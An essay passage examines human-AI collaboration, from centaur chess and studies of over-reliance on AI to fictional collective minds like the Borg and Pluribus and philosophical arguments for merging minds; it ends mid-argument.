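Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had the help of a chess program, a format Kasparov called "advanced chess". Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3. Both programs caught tactical mistakes, so his skill at calculating no longer gave him an advantage.

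In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and computers could enter. Teams of people and computers beat the strongest machines playing alone. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the tournament using three ordinary computers. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions. In the same year Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, won two games against Hydra and drew a third in a match that lasted months.

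Seven more of these tournaments took place by 2008. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) say that human-machine teams ("centaurs") consistently came first, although programs were already stronger than any human. That slightly overstates the teams' record, because an entry running on Hydra won the second tournament, and it is unclear how much its operators contributed. But for a few years, people clearly could improve the play of a machine that would have beaten them.

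### When the engines pulled ahead

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through tournaments held between 2000 and 2017. They played ordinary games, centaur games, and engine games, in which a program chose every move but a person had selected and tuned that program. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the same rating difference had almost no effect.

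This isn't surprising, since the players' average rating was just over 1,800 and their engines' was 3,155. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but by the usual formula a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 2,400 games.

One human skill still mattered. People who had done well in earlier centaur games went on to win more of them, and their success had no clear connection with their chess ability. Krakowski and colleagues think the skill lies in choosing engines, tuning them and exploiting the weaknesses of opponents' engines, but they looked for an explanation of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments and couldn't find one. They also compared people only with each other, not with unassisted engines, so a player who was simply good at leaving the engine alone would have come out ahead in their data too.

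In 2017 an engine won a large freestyle tournament on the Infinity Chess website, and the best centaur, a human and an engine playing as a team, came third. Kasparov said that year that he was still confident a centaur with the right operator could beat the top machines. One tournament can't prove him wrong, but the centaurs' advantage was no longer obvious.

### Almost every game is a draw

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because they may use any engine and think about a move for days. Wins used to be common. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. But in the 32nd final, which the American Jon Edwards won, 119 of the 136 games were draws.

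Even that figure overstates the players' influence on the results. The blog post *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) excludes the losses of a player who withdrew and a game that someone resigned in a level position. That leaves 119 real results, only three of them wins. Two of those wins came from one-move human blunders, so good human play decided at most one game. In the next final, one player counted 126 finished games without a win.

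Edwards believes he contributed something. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he recommends openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvring, even when the engine rates the position as exactly equal. He also describes taking 38 moves to force an opponent to advance one pawn one square, using a plan he says no computer would find. He may be right about the plan, but the game was a draw. A reply in the forum thread *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* points out that one of his wins came from an opponent who entered the wrong move and the other from one who quit.

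These draws don't prove that people add nothing, because if chess is a draw with best play, even a brilliant centaur can only draw against a good engine. Organizers of engine tournaments have the same problem, and The Spectator explains that they deal with it by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. Someone could test centaurs this way by having a centaur play against the same engine on its own, with each taking both sides of a few hundred such positions. Until then, the evidence that human input helps at the top level is little more than Edwards's testimony and one win in 119 games.

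### Why a weaker partner's good ideas go to waste

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to look at why the advantage disappears. One member was Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur. The other was Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When they disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. The table shows how teams of roughly equal partners did against another engine, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

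| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that simulated the rest of the game | 0.80 |

At its strongest setting, the engine in the second row would have scored about 0.94 by playing its own moves. As a manager, it scored only 0.50, probably because it evaluated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained network did better by learning which positions suited which partner.

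Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. The benefit of a team shrank, and soon neither the engine nor the network could beat Leela playing alone. The oracle still could, by using Maia's suggestion on the few occasions when it mattered. But the oracle could use the opponent's program to see how it would reply, so some of its success came from foresight that no real player has. The weaker partner may still have had something to offer, but nobody without that foresight could identify it.

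### What happens outside chess

Two different improvements are easy to confuse here. Write P(H) for how well the human does alone, P(A) for the AI alone, and P(H+A) for the two together. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, define them as follows:

- Augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H), the amount by which the AI improves the human's performance.
- Synergy is P(H+A) minus whichever is larger, P(H) or P(A). It is positive only if the team beats both of its members.

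A mediocre chess player who copies an engine's moves gets an enormous amount of augmentation and no synergy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments that reported 370 effects. On average, teams of a human and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone.

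The results depended greatly on which partner was stronger. Teams beat people by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

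Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks. The experiments were published between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so most tested much weaker systems than people use now. If the pattern holds, synergy should become rarer as AI improves, because the AI will be stronger than the human at more tasks.

A later experiment suggests that even augmentation isn't guaranteed. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could use a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they normally would. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than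 the people without them. The users often left important details out of their messages or didn't take up a correct suggestion. Newer chatbots may be better at drawing out missing details, but a stronger machine helps only if the person's final answer makes use of its knowledge.

### Accepting answers without checking

The obvious remedy is for the person to do what the machine recommends, but people can do this too readily. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave study "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

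The three experiments involved 1,372 people and used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

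People chose to consult the AI assistant on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right. This improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the AI was right.

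These people had some reason to rely on the assistant. At those rates, an assistant that is right with probability *p* changes accuracy by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points. This is positive whenever *p* is above 37.5%, so an assistant that was wrong more often than not could still have improved their scores. Few people also have time to check everything a usually reliable source tells them. Still, it is worrying that they missed so many of the errors when the problems were short and anyone could check an answer with simple arithmetic. Checking a superintelligence's reasoning would be much harder.

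### The cost of overruling a better partner

A person who wants to keep making the decisions has to be willing to overrule the machine. Suppose it gets 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, a woman working with it gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 decisions they will disagree 320 times. She will be right in 35 of those cases and the machine in 285. Her results depend on what she does about the disagreements:

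| What she does when they disagree | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 950 |
| Tosses a coin | 825 |
| Always follows her own judgement | 700 |
| Follows her own judgement only when she is right | 985 |

The last row shows that she can still contribute, but only if she can tell when she is right. If she relies on a hunch, it has to be more than eight times as likely to occur when she is right as when she is wrong, because 285 divided by 35 is about eight. If the machine's accuracy improves to 99.9%, the hunch has to be more than 400 times as likely. She is no worse at the task, but she now has hardly any good opportunities to intervene.

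Ciancarini and Pareschi describe human intervention as an "asymmetric error channel" because it has fewer and fewer chances to improve a decision but just as many to spoil it. They propose this as an interpretation of chess history and haven't measured it. The arithmetic also assumes that her mistakes and the machine's are independent. If the machine tended to fail on the cases that people find easy, she could safely overrule it much more often.

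Otherwise, each time she overrules the machine, she probably makes the result worse. But if she never overrules it, the result would be the same without her, and it is hard to see in what sense she is deciding.

One answer is that she chooses to defer and could stop. A patient who takes her doctor's advice hasn't lost her agency, and she doesn't need to reject some of it to prove that. This is a good answer as long as the person deferring would notice if something went badly wrong. But being able to step in helps little if she has stopped checking, and Shaw and Nave's participants missed plainly visible errors.

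She could also learn from the machine and then decide without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2025 experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that human games didn't contain and taught them to four elite grandmasters. Their play improved, and they chose their own moves for reasons they had learned. This is an attractive alternative to merging, but a human brain can learn only so much, so it won't keep her level with a machine that continues to improve.

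### Leaving the means to the machine

A more ambitious answer is that choosing the goal always mattered more than choosing the means. The woman can say what she wants and let the machine work out how to get it. A restaurant owner doesn't cook every meal, but it is still her restaurant if she decides what kind of place it should be. Ciancarini and Pareschi likewise think people can remain valuable for setting objectives after they stop being useful for choosing moves.

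We can't learn from chess whether people can set the aims and leave the means to a machine, because the rules of chess set the aim. In most of life, people find out what they want partly by looking at ways of getting it. Suppose a woman tells an AI that she wants to earn more, and it finds her a better-paid job in another city. When she imagines leaving her choir, she realizes that she doesn't want the money that much. If the AI had already signed the contract and rented her a flat, she might never have realized this. A good assistant would show her the choice first, but then she is judging means again. She can't leave them all to the AI without losing some chances to revise her aims.

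The machine may also advise her about the aims themselves. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested something like this on a small scale in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards, even though the assistant was only supposed to help them write. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so people's earlier views can't explain the difference. However, the survey came soon after the writing task, and an opinion about social media is very different from a life's ambition.

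Friends, parents and books shape people's aims too, and we still call those aims their own. Advice doesn't become manipulation just because it works. If an AI points out that the woman has always been happiest when teaching, and she remembers that this is true, she has a reason to become a teacher that doesn't depend on who mentioned it. But if the same AI, with its settings reversed, could have made her equally sure that she should become a banker, her conviction would depend far more on the settings than on her.

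The override dilemma does not clearly apply to disagreements about her aims, even if the AI could predict her future satisfaction better than she could. Whether teaching is the right life for her depends partly on what she decides to care about, whereas a chess move wins or loses whatever the player thinks of it. She could reasonably choose the life that the AI expected to make her slightly less happy. Someone who thinks that aims have correct answers, as Yudkowsky did in 1998, would have much less reason to let her do so.

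While the AI is separate from the person working with it, she can take some precautions against its influence. She can write down what she wants before she asks it anything, and compare the list with what she wants a year later. She can also put the same question to a second AI from a different company, or talk to a friend who uses neither. These precautions all require her to form a view that the AI hasn't already influenced, which she couldn't do if she shared her thoughts with it continuously.

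## The Borg as a model of a collective mind

The Borg are a collective whose members never stop sharing their thoughts. They have been villains in *Star Trek* since 1989, and Paul Hughes asked Yudkowsky about them in 1998. Danaher and Petersen, who defend collective minds, think the example makes such minds seem more inhuman than they need to be.

Most members of the Borg, called drones, were once ordinary people of various species. Machines replace one eye and usually one arm, and a constant link joins each drone to all the others. Drones have numbers for names and say "we" instead of "I". They pursue perfection by assimilating other species and their technology. In the later stories, a drone injects microscopic machines into the victim's blood, and the victim's skin turns grey within moments. The Borg ignore anyone too weak to threaten them or too backward to be worth assimilating. They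 tell everyone else that "resistance is futile". The 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact* added a Queen, who speaks for the Collective and in later episodes gives it orders.

### Drones who leave the Collective

In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg abduct Jean-Luc Picard, captain of the *Enterprise*, and turn him into a drone called Locutus. They use his knowledge of his own fleet to destroy it. His crew recapture him, use what they learn through him to defeat the Borg, and reverse his transformation. The Borg kept Picard's memories but not his loyalties, so he would have taken little comfort in his knowledge surviving in a larger mind.

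In "I, Borg" (1992), the same crew find an injured young drone called Third of Five. They plan to plant an unsolvable geometric puzzle in his mind and send him home so that the puzzle spreads through the Collective and disables it. The ship's doctor compares this to genocide. Cut off from the other Borg, the drone accepts the name Hugh, makes a friend and begins to say "I". Picard then drops the plan. Hugh could stay, but he goes back because he knows the Borg will come looking for him. The crew had nearly used him as a tool, and people object to the Borg partly because they treat individuals that way.

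"The Gift" (1997) is harder to judge. Kathryn Janeway, captain of the *Voyager*, has cut a drone called Seven of Nine off from the Borg, who took her as a small child. Seven can't bear the silence in her head. She demands to go back and accuses Janeway of assimilating her. Janeway replies, "You lost the capacity to make a rational choice the moment you were assimilated," as quoted in *The Gift* on Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki. She says she will choose for Seven until she is convinced that Seven can choose for herself. In Reactor's *Star Trek* (2020), a retrospective review, Keith DeCandido calls the separation a "horrific assault", though he accepts that Janeway had little choice.

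Janeway has a point, because life in the Collective created Seven's wish to return to it. But because Janeway treats the wish as a symptom, Seven can only prove she is able to choose by choosing what Janeway wants. Theme Ontology's *Dark Frontier* records that, in a 1999 story, Seven chooses *Voyager* over the Collective. This choice deserves more weight than her earlier demand to return, since she had by then lived both ways as an adult. It still doesn't prove Janeway right, because Seven's time among humans had shaped her too.

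"Unity" (1997) comes closest to asking whether a collective mind could be good. A storm has cut a shipload of drones off from the Borg, and the survivors are fighting over food on a nearby planet. One group, led by Riley Frazier, offers to heal *Voyager*'s wounded first officer, Chakotay, by briefly linking his mind with theirs. Green's *Unity* (2004) points out that he agrees only when close to death. The treatment works. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Voyager* (2020) quotes Chakotay's reaction: "I was so resistant to being linked – now I'm almost sorry it's over."

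Frazier then asks for help linking all the former drones on the planet, including the ones attacking her group, because she believes this would stop the fighting. Janeway refuses, fearing a new Collective. When the attacks resume, Frazier's group take over Chakotay's mind, make him stun a colleague, and use him to restore the link from the abandoned Borg ship. According to TrekCore's *Unity Synopsis*, the new collective then destroys the ship, releases Chakotay and thanks him.

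They acted in an emergency and they let Chakotay go, and both facts count in their favour. But they knew what it was like to lose control of their own minds, and they still took control of a friend's mind as soon as they needed him. Their enemies presumably had no say in the new link either. DeCandido complains in Reactor that the takeover of Chakotay "barely gets a comment".

### Consent and exit

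People condemn the Borg for several things: they take members by force, never let them go, use them as tools, allow no dissent, obey one Queen, conquer other species and join minds together. Some of these would be wrong on their own, and some might be unavoidable in any collective mind, but the wrong ones aren't necessarily the unavoidable ones.

Taking people by force would be wrong even if the collective treated them well and let them leave the next day, just as it is wrong to drag someone to a party she turns out to enjoy. In *We, Borg*, Sandberg considered whether a collective mind would need to take people by force. The essay is undated, but the newest works it cites are from 1997, so he probably wrote it that year or soon after.

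Sandberg describes three ways a collective can gain members: people join willingly in return for greater abilities, the collective takes them by force, or it creates them. He thinks unwilling members might cause more trouble than their brainpower was worth, because they would be disturbed and their discontent could spread quickly through the link. A collective could avoid this by wiping their minds and turning them into standard drones, but it would lose the distinctive skills and ideas that the Borg say they want.

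Members who grew up linked would probably adapt best. They couldn't consent beforehand, but children don't consent to their families or countries either. Most children can leave home when they grow up, though, while someone who has never thought alone may find leaving unbearable, as Seven did.

The Companion compares the Borg with officers in Starfleet, the heroes' own service, who also wear uniforms and follow orders but choose to join and are free to leave. An irreversible choice can still be acceptable. For example, a woman who donates a kidney can't get it back, but nobody has wronged her if she understood that. She can learn a good deal beforehand about life with one kidney, whereas nobody can learn nearly as much about life in a collective mind without joining one. The freedom to leave therefore matters more in a collective mind.

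A very close collective might be unable to offer that freedom. Sandberg expects that people could leave a loose network, although they might have trouble remembering or understanding what they had thought while linked. In a closer one, they would come to depend on each other for parts of their thinking, and the collective would work less well if members often joined and left. In the *Voyager* episode "Survival Instinct", three drones escape the Collective but stay linked to each other, and none of them knows where one ends and the others begin. The retrospective review *Star Trek* (2021) describes them as "freed from the Collective, but not fully individual". They want to separate completely but cannot do so just by deciding to.

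### Members as tools and the loss of dissent

The Borg readily sacrifice drones. Sandberg points out that a collective loses little this way if its members are almost identical or if it keeps backups of their minds. The human body does something similar, since the skin's protective outer layer is made of cells that died on schedule. A skin cell has no interests that can be harmed, but Hugh's recovery suggests that a drone may still be a person or could soon become one. A collective that isn't sure whether its members are people ought to treat them as people.

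Sandberg also warns that a collective's goals might eventually become incompatible with those of its founders. He points out that the goals of bodies and insect hives require sacrificing their members. But single-celled organisms and solitary animals still flourish, which he takes as a sign that collectives might not outcompete everybody else. That gives some comfort to people who fear they will have to merge to keep up.

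Losing dissent is less clearly a wrong. If members share all their evidence and end up agreeing, nobody has silenced anyone. But losing dissent can still make the collective's judgments worse. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the link makes them all think alike without giving them any new evidence, the group will be right only 60% of the time, however many members it has.

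Sandberg worries about this kind of groupthink, but he thinks a close link could also help. Members could show one another how they had reached their opinions, which would make those opinions easier to evaluate. A collective that pooled everyone's evidence might do better than a vote. So a collective mind doesn't need to suppress dissent, and it has good reason to let some members work on a question separately before they compare answers.

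A collective mind would also need protection against harmful ideas, which could spread through the link like a computer virus. Picard's crew planned to exploit this weakness with the geometric puzzle. Sandberg also expects some members to do less than their share of the work, and he notes that the network would make it easy to track what everyone was doing. The same tracking would make dissenters easy to find. In "Unimatrix Zero" (2000), some drones recover their individuality in a shared virtual world, and the Queen sends other drones in after them.

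### The Queen and the conquests

The Borg had no ruler for their first seven years on screen. Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore, who wrote *First Contact*, have said they added the Queen because the main characters needed someone to interact with besides mindless drones. Her presence is therefore weak evidence that a collective mind needs a ruler.

Sandberg suggests that the Borg Queen might organize the other drones, but he doubts that a collective needs anyone in that role. Connecting so many members is difficult. Linking each of 1,024 members directly to every other would take 523,776 links. Members would also spend so much time keeping up with one another that, beyond a certain size, adding more would reduce the work they got done. A hierarchy needs far fewer links, but the members at the top can become a bottleneck.

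A hypercube avoids both problems. Each of the 1,024 members has a different string of ten 0s and 1s, and two members are linked only if their strings differ in exactly one place. Each member then has ten links, and the whole collective has only 5,120. A message can reach anyone in at most ten steps, since each step can correct one digit, and nobody is at the centre. Sandberg also considers letting members arrange their own connections through something like a market.

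Having one person in charge isn't always wrong. An orchestra follows its conductor, but the players can resign and the orchestra can replace her. Much of what is wrong with the Queen's rule is that the drones can't leave, object or replace her. A network without an official centre could still have one in practice. If one member were a superintelligence, most of the ideas would come from it no matter how engineers arranged the links.

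Conquest is wrong whoever does it, and nations of separate individuals have often done it. Sandberg thinks a collective might regard only other collectives as real beings, which would make it easier to mistreat individuals, but he sees no particular reason it would have to. The effort of keeping everyone informed is also a practical reason for a collective not to grow forever.

### Stapledon and members who stay individuals

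Suppose a collective had none of these faults, so that its members joined knowingly, could leave, had a say and harmed nobody. The only thing left to object to would be unity itself, which people don't always dislike. Rao, in *Graph Minds*, observes that people like the idea of dissolving their individuality when they play, fight or pray together, but resist the idea that intelligence is social too.

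The novelist Olaf Stapledon described several kinds of collectives long before the Borg. In *Last and First Men*, from the early 1930s, the designers of a future human species can't safely enlarge a single brain beyond a certain weight, so they link specialized brains by radiation to form one mind. *Star Maker* (1937) includes a swarm of insect-like creatures that do farm and factory work consciously but without understanding what it is for. The swarm's mind, busy with invention and exploration, can no longer attend to this work, just as people can't attend to their own digestion.

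The swarm is disturbing even without a Queen or conquest, because its members are awake but have no part in the thinking that directs their lives. Someone who merged with a much stronger mind might end up in the same position. But this is a fault in how the swarm divides its work, and other collectives in *Star Maker* avoid it. On some planets, everyone belongs to a planetary mind while remaining an independent individual, and these planetary minds join to form galactic ones.

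Sandberg concludes that members of a collective could remain individuals. They might link only when they wanted to, or stay linked permanently but share only some levels of their minds. He thinks whether this is desirable depends on how much someone values individuality and autonomy. An extreme individualist would object that even a voluntary collective stunts people's development, and might think it right to break one up to free its members. Janeway does something similar when she separates Seven from the Borg. But if the members of a voluntary collective understand what they have joined and can leave, their unity doesn't seem to wrong anyone, even if some of them would have been better off alone.

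The Borg's coldness is also a weak argument against unity. Sandberg points out that people smile partly to show others how they feel. Drones who could feel each other's amusement directly would have no reason to smile, so a collective might look emotionless from outside while having a rich inner life.

### A kind collective that nobody agreed to join

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) removes most of what makes the Borg frightening, but its collective mind still joins people by force. A virus from space merges almost all of humanity into one peaceful, contented mind called the Others. They share every memory, refuse to kill any animal or plant, and apparently can't lie. They offer to bring Carol Sturka, a novelist and one of thirteen people immune to the virus, almost anything she asks for, including an atom bomb. But nobody agreed to join, more than 886 million people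 died in the merger, and the Others plan to transmit the virus's code to other planets.

| | The Borg | Frazier's group in "Unity" | The Others in *Pluribus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people agree to join? | No | Some did | Almost nobody did |
| Can they leave? | Only if someone rescues them | Chakotay could | The Others won't say |
| Is there one ruler? | Yes, since 1996 | No, though Frazier leads | No |
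| How do they treat outsiders? | Assimilate or ignore them | Help them, but take over Chakotay | Serve them while trying to convert them |

The Others learn to convert immune people by using each person's stem cells, but say they need permission to extract them. When Carol refuses, they set about getting the cells from eggs she had frozen years earlier. They respect her refusal of the procedure while working towards the result she was trying to prevent. Kusimayu, an immune teenager in Peru, joins willingly, but nearly everyone else on Earth was already part of the Others, so she would have had to live almost alone if she had refused.

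Writers disagree about this world. The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus* describes the Joining as "a radical loss of individuality". e-flux (2026) calls it an "imposed utopia" but attributes the show's success to the growing number of people who live alone and often feel isolated. Lara Translate's *In Defense of the Hive Mind* is more sympathetic to the Others. It contrasts them with a town's Facebook group, where a request for a restaurant recommendation draws many insults, and asks whether people would choose harsh solitude or shared happiness. But those aren't the only choices, because friends can make a person less lonely without merging with her.

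The Ethics Centre compares the series with the question Ivan Karamazov asks in Dostoevsky's novel, whether it would be right to make everyone happy by torturing one creature. It also mentions Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on a child's misery. The comparison fits the people who died in the Joining better than it fits Carol, because her unhappiness doesn't make anyone else happy, and her anger gives the Others seizures that kill many of them.

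How bad the Joining was depends mostly on what happened to the survivors. They share all their memories and agree about their goals, but the first season never makes clear whether any of them still has a mind of her own. If they don't, the Joining killed almost everybody, and the happiness now belongs to someone else. If they do, they are alive and content but joined a life they never chose. The Others' reports of happiness don't settle this, just as Schneider's customers couldn't prove they had survived by saying so. Forcing people to join was wrong either way, but it was far worse if it killed them.

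### What stories can tell us

Stories are useful here because writers can change one feature of a collective and leave the rest alone. Someone who objects to the Others in *Pluribus*, who are gentle and generous, must object to something besides the Borg's cruelty. If she doesn't object to Stapledon's planetary minds, she probably cares a lot about consent or about staying an individual. She could then ask whether she would still object to the Others if everyone had agreed to the Joining.

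But her reactions may also come from things that have nothing to do with collective minds. Drones have grey skin and move like zombies, and the Others eat protein made from human corpses. Sandberg notes that Western science fiction has often used hive minds as an allegory for communism or the anonymity of industrial society, so some of readers' horror may be about those instead.

Stories are much weaker evidence about how a real collective would turn out, because writers choose the outcome. Stapledon made his planetary minds benevolent, and *Star Trek*'s writers made the Borg ruthless. Seven learned to prefer *Voyager*, but a series set on a starship could hardly let a new main character return to the Borg after two episodes. The first season of *Pluribus* ends with Carol receiving her atom bomb and preparing to fight the Others. Gilligan originally had a different ending, which he changed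 after notes from executives at Apple and Sony.

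## A collective mind that asks for consent

Danaher and Petersen imagine that a collective much like the Borg visits Earth. It has absorbed countless other cultures, but it respects people's attachment to being individuals, so it lets each person choose whether to merge. This avoids the Borg's most obvious wrong, which is taking people by force, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should accept the offer.

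Danaher and Petersen argue that merging could be desirable and that a society of linked minds is one good future among several, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests. They don't argue that it is the best future or that everybody should join, and they oppose forcing anyone. By "society" they mean any group of two or more. The visitors stand in for the practical question of whether people should welcome or resist their present drift towards closer connection.

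They say they will focus on the extreme case, a complete hive mind, whose members no longer have any moral value of their own. But several of their arguments rely on a milder collective mind, whose members keep some individuality. A good reason to join the milder kind may not be a reason to join the extreme kind, so anyone the visitors approach should first ask which kind the visitors are offering.

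### Openness to other values

Danaher and Petersen begin with what they call a warm-up argument:

1. If moral norms vary and change dramatically across times and cultures, we should be open to the possibility that ours are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
2. Moral norms do vary and change in this way.
3. So we should be open to the possibility that ours are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
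4. The Western commitment to individualism is one of our current norms.
5. So we should be open to alternatives to individualism.

The first premise moves quickly from considering other values to experimenting with them. A woman who considers life in a hive mind and decides against it has lost nothing, but if she joins one to find out what it is like, she may never get her old life back.

The history also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The example is a white European man of the late 1700s, who would probably have endorsed slavery, denied women the legal rights of men and approved of torture. People who came to reject these views mostly did so by taking more individuals seriously. This history gives us good reason to suspect that some of our values are mistaken, but little reason to suspect that concern for individuals is one of them.

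Danaher and Petersen add that individualism is fairly recent and local. Early Greek societies put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self. These examples show that people can live by other values, but not that those values are better. A recent idea can still be right, as is the case with the idea that germs cause disease.

### Whether a collective's morality is too alien to judge

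The philosopher Tim Christie thinks people could hardly imagine the morality of a collective mind. His 2009 paper is mainly a reply to Parfit, who thought the boundary between one person and another is a "shallow" fact, more like a national border than a river. Christie answers that a shallow fact can still matter a great deal, and tries to show this by imagining creatures who lack the boundary. Danaher discusses two of these cases in *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

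In the first, creatures are just like humans except that when two unattached ones meet, they can't help shaking hands, and their hands then fuse for several years. Each feels what happens to the shared hand but keeps her own desires and can help or thwart the other's movements. Danaher points out that much of ordinary morality would have to change. Neither could promise to be anywhere without the other's agreement, and nobody could imprison a thief without also imprisoning the person attached to her.

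In the second case, creatures with separate bodies share one mind. If one remembers something, they all do, and if one wins the lottery, they are all elated. A single body would matter about as much as a cell does, and only the collective could deserve praise or blame. Christie finds it hard to imagine what morality would be like for such a species.

Danaher and Petersen treat this as an objection to their argument from openness, because people can't sensibly evaluate a way of life too different from their own. They reply that only the extreme case on their scale, where members share nearly all their thinking and experience, is that alien. People could move towards it gradually, and the values they hold at the time might justify each step. They also repeat that individualism is only one moral outlook among many.

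The reply about gradual steps explains how people might reach a hive mind, but it doesn't help them assess one beforehand. If each step changes people's values a little, the people who approve the twentieth step may have values that those who took the first would have rejected. The visitors also want an answer tomorrow, which leaves no time for gradual steps.

Christie's cases show that separateness matters to the morality of separate creatures, but they leave open whether joining, and so becoming a different kind of creature, would be bad. Danaher also doubts that the second case is coherent, because a single thinker has nobody to share with. He suspects that people fear collectives because they always imagine some remnant of the individual left inside, and that a complete merger might be less frightening. If it were, the only reason would be that no individual remained to object.

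### Whether intimacy needs someone else

Danaher and Petersen next argue that a hive mind would provide things people already value. They think it is enough if it provides some goods and makes up for any significant losses, since no way of life preserves every good. A devoted parent, for example, may have to give up some success at work.

The first good they cite is intimacy. People want to know each other fully, and sharing experience directly would remove the last barrier between them. They answer the objection that intimacy requires two people by saying that members of a milder collective would still be separate, and that nothing in the "inner logic of intimacy" rules out merging completely.

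The first reply is right, but it supports only the milder collective. The second depends on the assumption that if getting closer is good, having no distance left must be best. Two singers in harmony may want to blend their voices ever more closely, but they lose the harmony if they end up singing the same note in the same voice.

People also value intimacy partly because the other person could turn away and doesn't. A woman tells her husband what she is most ashamed of, and he stays. If they had merged into one mind, that mind would know the shameful fact about its own past, but nobody else would have heard it and stayed. So intimacy gives the couple a reason to share much more than people can now, but to stop before they become one mind.

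Danaher defended merging again in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), a debate with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who took the more sceptical side.

### Achievement, impartiality and meaning

The second argument is about solving problems. Danaher and Petersen claim that an untrained human alone in the wild would die sooner than an untrained chimpanzee, because people survive on knowledge that others have built up. Scientists now need large teams for discoveries that one genius might once have made, and sometimes no single author understands the whole of a paper. Danaher and Petersen conclude that to stay prosperous and inventive, people will have to unite their aims and reasoning more closely, perhaps as closely as a hive mind.

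They are right that a cure for cancer matters more than who finds it. But a cure matters because of the people who have cancer, and large teams already look for one without giving up their separate minds. The need for more cooperation doesn't show that researchers would cooperate best as a single mind.

The third good is impartiality. Danaher and Petersen think belief in a separate self makes people selfish. Parfit wrote that he felt closer to other people once he stopped believing his existence was a deep further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. Some Buddhists likewise trace greed, pride and jealousy to attachment to the self. A hive mind would have no separate selves to favour, and Danaher and Petersen call this a "perfected form of impartial altruism".

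Altruism means caring about others, so a hive mind isn't being altruistic when it feeds all its own bodies. It might also be completely selfish towards everyone outside it. Lyreskog and colleagues see no clear reason why a collective mind would be more impartial than an individual one.

A milder collective would be more likely to provide this benefit. If its members stayed separate but felt one another's hunger, none of them could comfortably ignore it. Even so, Parfit became less self-centred without merging with anyone, by changing his mind about a philosophical question.

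The last good is a meaningful life. According to most secular theories, meaning comes from having satisfying experiences, producing something valuable, or both. Danaher and Petersen point out that a collective could do both. Robert Nozick thought meaning comes from connecting with something beyond one's own limits, and becoming part of a larger mind would do that. Danaher and Petersen add that a collective might live forever, as companies outlive their founders.

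A collective's life could therefore have meaning, but the woman deciding whether to join wants to know whether her own life would. A company's survival doesn't help its dead founder, except insofar as he cared about the company. Danaher and Petersen can't easily liken dissolving into the collective to euthanasia and also recommend it as a way to live longer, unless they agree with Parfit that what matters in survival can continue after the person is gone.

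Only the milder collective clearly provides intimacy and impartiality. Achievement and meaning could exist in a hive mind, but they would belong to the hive mind, not to the people who joined it.

### Three objections

Danaher and Petersen answer three objections. The first is that people can't easily give up individualism. Christine Korsgaard argues that even if Parfit is right about identity, a person has one body and many competing desires, so she has to settle on one plan and act as a single agent. They give four replies:

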